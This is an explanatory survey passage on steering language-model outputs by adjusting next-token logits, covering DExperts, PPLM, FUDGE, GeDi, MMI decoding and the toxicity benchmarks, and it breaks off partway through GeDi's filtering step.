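# Logit arithmetic for controlled text generation before instruction tuning

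## Next-token scores and what adding them does

Logit arithmetic is a way of controlling what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and before each piece it computes a score, called a logit, for every piece that could come next. Logit arithmetic changes these scores, usually by adding or subtracting the scores of other models. For instance, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) makes a large model write less abuse by adding the scores of a small model trained on inoffensive comments and subtracting those of another trained on abusive comments. GeDi (2020), FUDGE (2021) and contrastive decoding (2022) use similar methods.

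These methods predate the widespread use of instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on requests and good answers. At the time, researchers worked mostly with base models, which have learned only to predict text. Many could not afford to retrain the largest models or had no access to their weights, the numbers set by training, but they could access the output scores.

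### From tokens to probabilities

Tokens are pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, the base model in many of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues built this vocabulary by merging sequences of bytes that often occur together (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*), so a common word usually takes one token and a rare word takes several.

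At each step the model computes one logit per token from the text so far. Logits can be positive or negative and mean little singly. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With z(v) for the logit of token v,

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

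Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens at that step, and the rest of the arithmetic follows from this.

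### Adding multiplies, subtracting divides

Suppose a second model with the same vocabulary gives token v the probability Q(v). Multiply its logits by a weight w, add them to those of the base model, and apply the softmax. Since exp(log P + w log Q) equals P × Q^w, the new probability of v is

P(v) × Q(v)^w, divided by the total over all tokens.

So adding logits multiplies the two models' probabilities and renormalises. With a negative w, the same formula divides by the second model's probability.

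An invented example shows the size of the effect. The prompt is "The soup was", the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the second model was trained on negative restaurant reviews.

| Next token | Base model | Review model | Review model added (w = 1) | Review model subtracted (w = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| awful | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

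"Hot" stays twice as likely as "cold" throughout because the review model gives both words the same probability. A second model changes the odds between two words only when it gives them different probabilities. Subtracting the scores of a model of bad reviews can therefore remove the language typical of those reviews while leaving the relative odds of most cooking words largely unchanged.

Researchers often use two extra models, an expert trained on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert trained on text with the unwanted one. They subtract the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiply the difference by a steering strength α, and add it to the base model's logits. The new probability of token v is proportional to P(v) × (P⁺(v) / P⁻(v))^α, where P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities from the base model, expert and anti-expert. When the expert and anti-expert give a token the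 same probability, the log-ratio log(P⁺(v) / P⁻(v)) is zero and the token's score does not change. Features shared by their training texts, such as the chatty style of online comments, therefore tend to cancel.

The word "expert" comes from Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002). Hinton wanted an alternative to the mixture, which averages several probability models and so can never be sharper than its members. A product of experts multiplies the models and renormalises, so each expert needs to capture only one constraint. In Hinton's example for sentences, one expert checks whether the tenses agree and another puts adjectives of size before adjectives of colour. A sentence that breaks either rule gets a low probability from one expert, which lowers the product. Hinton's products are defined over whole data vectors, such as a full sequence, and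 are hard to sample from because renormalising requires a sum over all possible vectors. Multiplying at each token avoids this problem because the sum covers only the vocabulary.

A negative weight formally fits this scheme, because Hinton notes that a factor need not be a probability so long as it is positive, and the reciprocal of a softmax probability is always positive. But it goes beyond what an ordinary expert can do. A probability is at most one, so an ordinary expert can never raise a token's score, whereas a reciprocal has no upper limit. Suppose the soup example also includes a stray token with a probability of one in ten thousand under the base model and one in ten million under the review model. Division gives it a value of 1,000, against 3 for "hot", and after renormalising it takes more than 99 per cent of the probability, even though it was very unlikely under both models.

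Subtracting scores also removes a guarantee. Hinton cites a result that when the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the weighted product is at least as close to the true distribution as its members are on average. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The result holds because the product's total before renormalising cannot exceed one. Weights of 1, α and −α still sum to one, but the product's total can exceed one, and the product can end up further from the true distribution than its members are on average. Someone steering a model away from abuse does not want an accurate copy of web text, so this is not in itself an objection to subtraction, but it does mean that the case for subtraction has to rest on experiments.

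### The base models and how they wrote

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It came in four sizes, from 117 million parameters by Radford and colleagues' count to 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the training objective as only predicting the next word. The training data was 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version, citing the risk of misuse. In 2020 it introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept nearly the same architecture and trained it on 300 billion tokens, about 60 per cent of them from a filtered crawl of the web. Outside researchers used GPT-3 through an interface on OpenAI's servers.

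Both models could write a convincing page, but whether they did depended heavily on the method for picking tokens from the probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Beam search approximates the search for the most probable text overall. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each, retains the most probable results and repeats. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability.

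*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods on GPT-2 Large, the second-largest GPT-2 model, using 5,000 continuations of web documents per method. One measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1/12 would have a perplexity of 12. Another measure was the share of passages that ended in a loop, with a phrase of two or more tokens repeating at least three times.

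| How tokens were picked | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human text, for comparison | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the top 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search can get stuck repeating itself. Given a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again. Human writing regularly uses less predictable words. Holtzman and colleagues suspected that larger models with the same training objective would not solve the problem, because people avoid stating the obvious. Results from GPT-3 partly support this, since Brown and colleagues still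 reported samples that repeated themselves, contradicted themselves or lost coherence over long passages.

Plain sampling seldom loops, but its text drifts, and one sampled passage about stranded whales included an invented animal called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but whose combined probability is too high. If the tail holds 2 per cent of the probability at each step, a text of 200 tokens has less than a 2 per cent chance of containing no tail tokens. Each bad token also becomes part of the context for all the tokens that follow.

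The remedy is truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus or top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This set shrinks where the next word is nearly certain and grows where many words are plausible. Both methods then scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later justified truncation in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability.

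Truncation matters more when logits are subtracted. Removing a token sets its logit to minus infinity, and no finite score from another model can restore it. If the base model's probabilities determine which tokens are removed before any arithmetic, the stray token in the soup example can't be chosen. This also limits steering, because a good word outside the candidate set can't be chosen however high the expert scores it.

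### Toxic text and how researchers counted it

The other fault of the base models was that they wrote toxic text without being asked to. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the test that most later detoxification work uses. They took 100,000 sentences from an open replica of GPT-2's training data, drawing equally from four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half to use the first half as a prompt. About 77,000 of these prompts are non-toxic according to Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that readers would find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to leave the discussion.

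For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and the classifier scores each one for toxicity. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, the small GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, roughly a thousand times larger, did no better, with figures of 0.52 and 0.50.

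A toxicity probability of 0.48 means that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 48% of prompts, which can happen when far fewer than half of its continuations are toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, 2.6 toxic continuations in a hundred would produce this score. Because risks differ between prompts, the true average must be somewhat higher. The measure suits a developer who worries about the worst thing a system will say in 25 tries. It depends on the number of tries and on the classifier, Perspective API, whose biases Gehman and colleagues acknowledge. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody can repeat the measurements with the original scorer.

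Gehman and colleagues looked for the source of the toxicity in the training data. In GPT-2's corpus, 4.3 per cent of documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, and at least 63,000 documents had circulated on Reddit forums that the site later banned or restricted.

A model can get a perfect toxicity score by writing nonsense or by repeating the same bland sentence 25 times, so experiments also report perplexity and distinct n-grams. To measure fluency, Liu and colleagues compute the perplexity of the continuations under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and treat lower values as more fluent. But repetitive text can also have low perplexity. In the table of decoding methods, a loop has a perplexity near 1.5, far below that of human prose. Distinct n-grams help detect this repetition. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the measure is the number of different n-grams among the 25 continuations divided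 by the length of the text, computed for single tokens, pairs and triples. Loops and stock phrases lower this score, but gibberish can score as high as varied prose, so the two measures should be used together.

Gehman and colleagues also tested ways to reduce toxicity in GPT-2, two of which changed only the output scores. On non-toxic prompts, a blocklist that set the probability of swearwords and slurs to zero lowered the toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.43. Instead adding a learned bonus for harmlessness to each token's logit lowered it to 0.39. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents, which changes the weights, lowered it to 0.23. The blocklist and the bonus treat a word the same way wherever it appears, but much abuse consists of ordinary words in a particular order. A second language model can supply a different correction for every context, so these results may understate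 how much can be achieved by changing only the output scores.

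## Early reweighting of next-word scores, 2015 to 2019

An early reason to subtract one language model's scores from another's was to make chatbots less dull. By 2015 several groups had trained neural networks on millions of messages paired with replies, and the resulting chatbots answered almost everything with a stock phrase. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) examined one trained on film subtitles. For the question "How old are you?", it ranked "I don't know" first and "Twenty-five" much further down. Four stock phrases made up 32 per cent of its replies.

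The chatbot searched for the most probable reply given the message. "I don't know" is a passable answer to nearly any question, so it always has a fairly high probability. For a question about age, the remaining probability is split among dozens of possible ages.

### Subtracting the probability of the reply

Li and colleagues proposed to score a reply by its mutual information with the message, a measure of how much the two have to do with each other. For a message S and a reply T it is

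log [ p(S, T) / (p(S) × p(T)) ].

The ratio compares how often the message and reply occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Since p(S, T) equals p(S) × p(T | S), the p(S) cancels and leaves log p(T | S) − log p(T). The first term is the chatbot's ordinary score. The second comes from a language model of replies that has no access to the message. A stock phrase is probable under both models, so the subtraction removes most of its advantage. Li and colleagues added a weight λ to control the size of the penalty:

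score(T) = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T).

This is the negative weight of the soup example, applied to a general model of replies instead of a model of bad reviews.

Bayes' rule gives a second version with no subtraction in it. The rule states that log p(T) = log p(T | S) + log p(S) − log p(S | T). Substitute this into the score, drop the term in p(S), which is the same for every candidate reply, and the result is

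score(T) = (1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T).

The new term needs a reverse model, trained with messages and replies swapped, that estimates the probability of the message given the reply. "I don't know" could answer many questions, so the reverse model assigns a low probability to any particular one, and the reply scores badly.

The two formulas rank replies identically in theory but differ in practice, partly because the probabilities from separately trained networks don't satisfy Bayes' rule exactly, and partly because the reverse model can score only finished replies. Li and colleagues therefore used beam search to generate a long list of candidate replies from the chatbot, then reranked them with the reverse model. Subtraction doesn't require such a list because both of its models give a probability for every possible next word.

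Subtraction could also produce ungrammatical replies, because the term log p(T) penalises fluent replies along with dull ones. In theory a λ below 1 should prevent this, since an ungrammatical reply loses more from the first term than it gains from the second. But that argument assumes that the two models give bad words roughly similar probabilities. If the model of replies gives a bad word a far lower probability than the chatbot does, the word can still get the highest score, like the stray token in the soup example. With tens of thousands of words to choose from, at least one such gap is likely. Li and colleagues found that their system tended to select ungrammatical replies that p(T | S) had not penalised enough.

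They fixed this by applying the penalty only to the first few words of a reply. The opening words largely determine the rest, so most of the gain in variety comes from them. The ungrammatical stretches tended to come late, especially in long sentences, where the message influences the network less and the words already written influence it more. A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than a sharp cut-off.

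The experiments used 23 million Twitter conversations and, separately, the film subtitles. BLEU measures how much the word sequences in a system's reply overlap with those in human replies, on a scale from 0 to 100. Distinct-2 is the distinct n-gram score for pairs of words.

| Method | Twitter: BLEU | Twitter: distinct-2 | Subtitles: BLEU | Subtitles: distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.014 |
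| Greedy decoding | 4.51 | 0.148 | not reported | not reported |
| Subtraction | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Reranking with the reverse model | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.030 |

Reranking did better on Twitter, but subtraction did better on the subtitles. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the candidate lists. The subtitle chatbot's lists contained little except stock phrases, and reranking can only choose from the list. Subtraction changes the search itself, so it can find other replies. For the line "How come you never say it?", it produced "Because I don't want to hurt you", while beam search gave "I don't know".

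The gains are real but somewhat smaller than they appear. On Twitter, greedy decoding achieves over half of subtraction's improvement in distinct-2 and needs no extra computation. The Twitter test set was also designed to favour interesting replies. Human judges preferred reranking to plain beam search by a small margin, but they were told to favour specific replies over generic ones, and they did not rate subtraction.

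In a follow-up, *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) trained models to estimate from a partial reply how well the reverse model would score the finished one. They added this estimate to each candidate word's score during the search. On film subtitles, BLEU was 1.45 for beam search, 1.72 for reranking and 1.87 for the new method. The classifier in FUDGE also predicts a property of the whole text from its opening words.

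### Weighted decoding

Mutual information addresses only dullness. Weighted decoding lets a user add any preference to the score of the next word v:

score(v) = log P(v) + Σ wᵢ fᵢ(v),

where each feature fᵢ measures some property of the word and each weight wᵢ sets how much it counts. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, used the formula in a poetry generator with sliders for style. A separate component enforced metre and rhyme. The eight features were simple lookups, such as membership of a list of curse words, a sentiment score from a dictionary, the square of the word's length, or a shared first consonant with the previous word. Words that the user asked for got a bonus of 5, which multiplies a word's odds against any unaffected word by about 148.

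In 62 sessions, users rated a default poem and then at least five variants made with the sliders. The default was rated best in 10 per cent of sessions, but it would have won no more than about one in six even if the sliders had done nothing useful. Ghazvininejad and colleagues then ran a better test, using the ratings to choose new default weights. In a direct comparison, users preferred the new defaults in 59 per cent of cases.

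Large weights can make replies incoherent, as *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) showed with a chatbot that got a bonus for rare words. Told that someone was studying law, the unsteered bot replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" At a weight of 3, it added a question about how long they had been studying. At 7 it claimed to have majored in "practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it wrote scraps of several languages. The weight at which replies stopped making sense varied between messages, so no single setting was safe. Features defined on single words also fail to capture the intended behavior. A bonus for question words produced "Who? When? How?", and a penalty on them discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit".

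See and colleagues compared weighted decoding with conditional training, which labels every training example with the attribute and lets the user pick a label afterwards. Conditional training could set the share of replies containing a question anywhere from 1.4 to 97.7 per cent and mostly kept the replies well formed. But conditionally trained models barely learned to make replies relevant to the message, while weighted decoding could force relevance with a higher weight. Judges found a chatbot with a moderate rare-word weight of 4 more interesting than the same chatbot without it in 75.5 per cent of comparisons, against 56.2 per cent for the conditionally trained version, though separate ratings showed some loss of fluency and sense.

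Word lists ignore context, but a trained classifier, or discriminator, can use it. *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2018) added four discriminators to a recurrent language model that continued novels and hotel reviews. One used repetitiveness to distinguish human continuations from the model's own. Another distinguished true continuations from random ones, a third scored word choice, and the fourth detected sentences that contradicted or restated earlier ones. The total score was the language model's log-probability plus a weighted sum of the four discriminator scores. This total corresponds to a product of experts when the discriminator scores are log-probabilities. At each step, the system extended each of ten partial texts with its ten most probable next words under the language model, scored the hundred results with the discriminators,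 and sampled ten to keep.

On hotel reviews, crowd workers preferred the combined system in 47 per cent of cases and the plain language model in 34 per cent. When Holtzman and colleagues tested the discriminators one at a time, only the repetition model improved overall quality, by 50 per cent to 27. The other three did about as well as the plain model or slightly worse. Reducing repetition also mattered most for See and colleagues, whose chatbot came close to human ratings on nearly every measure once they penalised it for repeating itself. In both experiments the unsteered system used beam search, which tends to produce repetitive text. Much of the benefit of early weighted decoding therefore came from correcting a problem caused by the search method. The results are weaker evidence that reweighting can change what a model writes about or how it interacts with people.

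Discriminators also added a lot of computation to weighted decoding. A dictionary feature needs one lookup per word, but a discriminator has to run once for every candidate it scores. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that would mean 50,257 runs to write a single token. Holtzman and colleagues limited this to a hundred runs by letting the language model choose the candidates, so a discriminator could never introduce a word from outside the model's top ten for each text. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) made the amount of computation their main argument for a classifier built from a language model, which can score the whole vocabulary at once.

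### CTRL and PPLM, the methods to beat

Two systems from 2019 became the standard comparisons for later methods. One was *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which scaled up class-conditional training to a model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text. Each training sequence began with a control code naming its source, such as Wikipedia, product reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The model learned p(text | code), so a user can steer it by choosing the code. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider with the horror code, and about a satisfied customer and a rating of 4.0 with the reviews code.

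CTRL needs no second model when generating text, but all the work of learning control is done in training, which took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips. The codes also had to be fixed before training. Krause and colleagues add that a code of this kind is less useful for specifying what to avoid, such as toxicity, and that it pulls every text towards the style of its source. CTRL can also be used as a classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities it gives a passage under different codes indicate which source the passage most resembles. GeDi builds on this use.

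Keskar and colleagues also tried to stop repetition loops under near-greedy decoding by dividing the logit of every token already used by about 1.2. This lowers a positive logit but raises a negative one (−6 becomes −5). Adding a constant to all logits normally leaves the probabilities unchanged, but here it can make a logit change sign, so that the penalty raises a repeated token's score instead of lowering it. Subtracting a fixed amount from the logits of used tokens would avoid this problem.

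PPLM, short for plug and play language model, leaves the base model's weights alone, as logit arithmetic does, but intervenes earlier in the computation. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with an attribute model that could be as simple as a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute. GPT-2 stores vectors called keys and values for each token it has processed, and later predictions depend on the earlier text only through them. For every new token, PPLM goes through these steps:

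1. It runs GPT-2 and computes how probable the wanted attribute is according to the attribute model.
2. It calculates the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the stored keys and values would raise that probability fastest, and shifts them that way. A penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the new predictions near the original ones. This step runs three to ten times.
3. It runs GPT-2 again with the altered keys and values to get a new next-token distribution.
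4. It multiplies the new distribution, raised to a power between 0.8 and 0.95, by the original raised to the remainder, renormalises, and samples from the top ten tokens.

The last step is logit arithmetic, a weighted average of two sets of logits. Dathathri and colleagues could also generate several texts and keep the one the attribute model scored highest. Human judges assessed whether the texts had the intended topic or sentiment and rated their fluency from 1 to 5.

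| Method | On topic | Topic: fluency | Intended sentiment | Sentiment: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| PPLM, single text | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |
| CTRL | 50.0% | 3.63 | 76.7% | 3.54 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 3.48 | 18.9% | 3.67 |

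PPLM roughly matched CTRL without training the language model. For sentiment, though, picking the best of several ordinary GPT-2 texts worked as well as the gradient steps without reducing fluency. The comparisons are also rough, because judges rated CTRL and weighted decoding in separate rounds, and PPLM's sentiment score fell as low as 61.1 per cent in those rounds.

Dathathri and colleagues concluded from the topic results that shifting a model's hidden state works better than reweighting its output. They reasoned, plausibly, that a bonus for listed words raises only those words' scores, whereas the gradient steps also made related words more likely. One science text, for example, mentioned philosophers before it reached any word on the list. But their weighted decoding did not change sentiment compared with unsteered GPT-2. This may only reflect a weak set of scores, so it is poor evidence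 about the limits of reweighting.

PPLM also cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent on prompts optimised to make GPT-2 write racist abuse. On ordinary prompts that named one of three ethnic or religious groups, the share fell from 12 to 4 per cent for one group and from 10 to 6 per cent for another, but rose from 8 to 10 per cent for the third.

The gradient steps make PPLM slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token on GPT-2 XL with ten updates, compared with 0.06 seconds for the model alone, so a text of 256 tokens takes about 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds. PPLM also needs access to the model's internal state, so people using GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface could not use it.

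## Steering with a classifier through Bayes' rule: FUDGE and GeDi

Like weighted decoding, FUDGE and GeDi steer by adding something to the next-token scores. They use Bayes' rule to decide what to add.

### The rule behind both methods

Let *a* be an attribute of a finished text, such as being a positive review. The aim is to sample from the base model's distribution over texts, restricted to those with the attribute. Rejection sampling does this exactly by generating whole texts from the model and discarding those without the attribute. But if only one text in ten thousand has it, getting one takes ten thousand attempts on average.

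Steering at each token avoids the waste. Write x for the text so far and v for a candidate next token. The probability that v comes next and that the finished text has the attribute can be split in two ways:

P(v | x) × P(a | x, v) = P(a | x) × P(v | x, a).

Dividing by P(a | x), which is the same for every candidate, gives

P(v | x, a) ∝ P(v | x) × P(a | x, v).

The left side is the distribution we want. The right side is the base model's probability for v times the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if v comes next. This is equivalent to adding log P(a | x, v) to the logit of each token v.

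Here is the soup example again, with invented probabilities that the review will turn out positive.

| Next token | Base model | Chance of a positive review | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.79 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.20 |
| awful | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.455, which is the chance of a positive review if the base model continues unsteered. Since P(a | x, v) can't exceed one, no token's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/0.455, or about 2.2. This limit protects against the stray tokens that subtracting scores can boost too much.

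With the correct P(a | x, v) at every step, the token probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole text given a, so the method samples from the same distribution as rejection sampling. However, P(a | x, v) is hard to compute. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, write it as a sum over every possible continuation, each weighted by its probability under the base model. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 3 × 10²³ continuations of only five tokens, which is too many to sum directly.

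FUDGE and GeDi both use a trained model to estimate the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute, which is a sum over all possible continuations weighted by how likely the base model is to write them. Weng and colleagues object that the trained model has to learn these likelihoods implicitly, which makes it hard to train reliably. Their system, TRACE, replaces the base model in this sum with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text for which the sum can be computed exactly. This adds about 10 per cent to the generation time. TRACE's classifier only multiplies together one weight per token, yet Weng and colleagues report better detoxification than with the neural classifiers of GeDi and FUDGE, which suggests that a good estimate of the likely continuations can make up for a crude classifier.

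### FUDGE: training a classifier on unfinished texts

FUDGE stands for Future Discriminators for Generation. An ordinary classifier learns from finished texts and may classify the first half of a sentence poorly. Yang and Klein (2021) therefore trained the FUDGE classifier on prefixes. They cut off each labelled text after every token and gave each prefix the label of the complete text. A formal letter of 50 tokens yields 50 training examples, all labelled formal. The classifier learns how often a given prefix leads to a text with the attribute.

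At each step of generation FUDGE does the following:

1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities, and FUDGE keeps the 200 most probable tokens.
2. The classifier reads the text so far with each of the 200 tokens appended, and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute.
3. FUDGE adds the logarithm of this estimate to the token's log-probability, renormalises, and picks the next token.

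The classifier must use the same tokens as the base model but can be much smaller. Yang and Klein mostly used small three-layer recurrent networks. The limit of 200 candidates saves computation with little loss in performance. In their topic experiment, described below, the success score was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

Predicting the finished text lets FUDGE prepare for a constraint that applies only later. In one poem, it had to end a ten-syllable line with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed but come too early. FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. A bonus for rhyming words would have favoured "clear" immediately. Predicting the finished text also affects which distribution FUDGE samples from, because the Bayesian rule holds only for predictions about finished texts.

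#### Couplets

Yang and Klein's hardest test was completing a rhyming couplet given its first line. They took the first lines from the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed), rhyme with the given line and end a sentence. A program checked all three conditions.

To generate couplets, FUDGE trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and punctuation and added their log-probabilities to the logits of GPT-2 Medium. Adding them is correct if the three conditions are independent of one another given the text so far, which is roughly true here. The training data consisted of 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium, with almost no correct couplets. Because each classifier learned only one condition, they did not need examples that met all three.

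| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

The fine-tuned model was class-conditional, like CTRL, and took the metre, rhyme sound and sentence ending as labels. FUDGE succeeded about twice as often as this model, and its output was equally grammatical but had higher perplexity. Some loss of fluency is expected because lines that scan and rhyme are improbable under GPT-2. Shakespeare's score is mostly due to the checker rejecting archaic pronunciations, loose rhymes and words missing from its dictionary.

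PPLM's score of zero is harder to interpret. Its classifiers take GPT-2's last hidden layer as input, and Yang and Klein found that these classifiers predicted metre and rhyme very badly. They suspect that this layer doesn't hold the information in an accessible form. If so, the result shows the value of a classifier that takes the words themselves as input, but it gives little evidence about whether gradients or output scores control generation better. Yang and Klein also point out that a system like the poetry generator Hafez could succeed every time by forbidding every word that breaks the metre, but FUDGE is meant for attributes such as formality, which no single word determines.

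#### Topics and translation

The topic experiment repeats PPLM's task, so it tests Dathathri and colleagues' conclusion that shifting the hidden state works better than reweighting the output. Yang and Klein used similar word lists for seven topics but trained a classifier to predict whether a given word would appear anywhere in the rest of the text. They measured success by how many distinct related words from outside the list appeared in each text, on average.

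| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Distinct pairs of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Fixed bonus for listed words | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The fixed bonus often made the model repeat the listed words. FUDGE also changed the output scores, but in a direct comparison human judges found 74 per cent of its texts on topic, against 45 per cent of PPLM's, and rated them slightly more fluent (4.16 against 4.05 out of 5). One text about space introduced a "mysterious ship" before any word from the list, because a ship leads easily to the listed word "Earth". Dathathri and colleagues had credited changes in the hidden state with this kind of gradual approach. The weakness they found in weighted decoding seems to have come from scoring each word in isolation.

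FUDGE generated all 420 texts in about 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. PPLM could have done better by generating several texts and keeping the best, but Yang and Klein left that step out to make the comparison fair.

In the third experiment, FUDGE made machine translations from Spanish to English slightly more formal. With a translation model that Yang and Klein had not adapted to conversational speech, FUDGE raised average formality from 0.45 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and BLEU from 16.98 to 17.96. A separate model that rewrote the translations in a formal style raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.87 because it lost the meaning. Many of FUDGE's changes only corrected punctuation or capital letters.

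The classifier's training data may explain part of the difference between tasks. Bayes' rule requires the probability that the base model's own continuation will have the attribute. For couplets and topics, the classifier learned this from text written by GPT-2. For translation, it learned from people's formal and informal messages about entertainment and music, so it estimates whether those people would finish a sentence formally. Translation also leaves little freedom to change the wording, because the output must keep the meaning of the Spanish source.

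### GeDi: a class-conditional model as the classifier

FUDGE runs its classifier on every candidate token. GeDi, short for generative discriminator, scores the whole vocabulary with two passes through a small class-conditional language model. CTRL, which Keskar and colleagues had also used as a classifier, is the same kind of model.

Take a class-conditional model trained on film reviews labelled positive or negative. Write c for the wanted label and c̄ for its opposite. For a text x, Bayes' rule gives

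P(c | x) = P(c) P(x | c) / [P(c) P(x | c) + P(c̄) P(x | c̄)].

The model computes P(x | c) when the text is labeled "positive" and P(x | c̄) when it is labeled "negative". A single pass under either label also gives a probability for every possible next token v. Multiplying these by the stored probability of the text so far gives P(x, v | c) and P(x, v | c̄), and the formula turns each pair into a class probability.

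The class-conditional model was trained on whole labeled reviews, so the class probability it assigns to an unfinished text is also a prediction about the finished text. But that prediction assumes the text will continue as a film reviewer would write it, which may differ from how GPT-2 would continue it.

#### Length normalisation

The unmodified formula fails on long texts. If the wanted label makes each token more likely by an average log-ratio of only 0.2, the total after 100 tokens is 20 and the class probability is 0.999999998. No single next token can change that noticeably, so every candidate gets nearly the same score and steering stops. A similar problem occurs when a text starts out strongly favoring the other label, because the class probability is then close to zero for every candidate.

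Krause and colleagues therefore raise P(x | c) and P(x | c̄) to the power s/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and s is a scale learned in training. This replaces the sum of the log-ratios with s times their average. The prior P(c) comes from a learned bias for each class. Dividing by t keeps the classifier responsive, but the result is no longer exact Bayes' rule, and each token's influence shrinks as the text grows.

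#### The exponent and the filter

GeDi also strengthens the classifier by raising its probability to a power ω:

new probability of v ∝ P(v | x) × P(c | x, v)^ω.

Krause and colleagues set ω to 30 in most experiments. They then filter the vocabulary by ranking the tokens by class probability and keeping the highest-ranked ones until their combined probability under the steered distribution reaches a threshold ρ. They also keep every token with a class probability above a second threshold τ, since these tokens are already likely enough to lead to the wanted class. All other tokens get probability zero.

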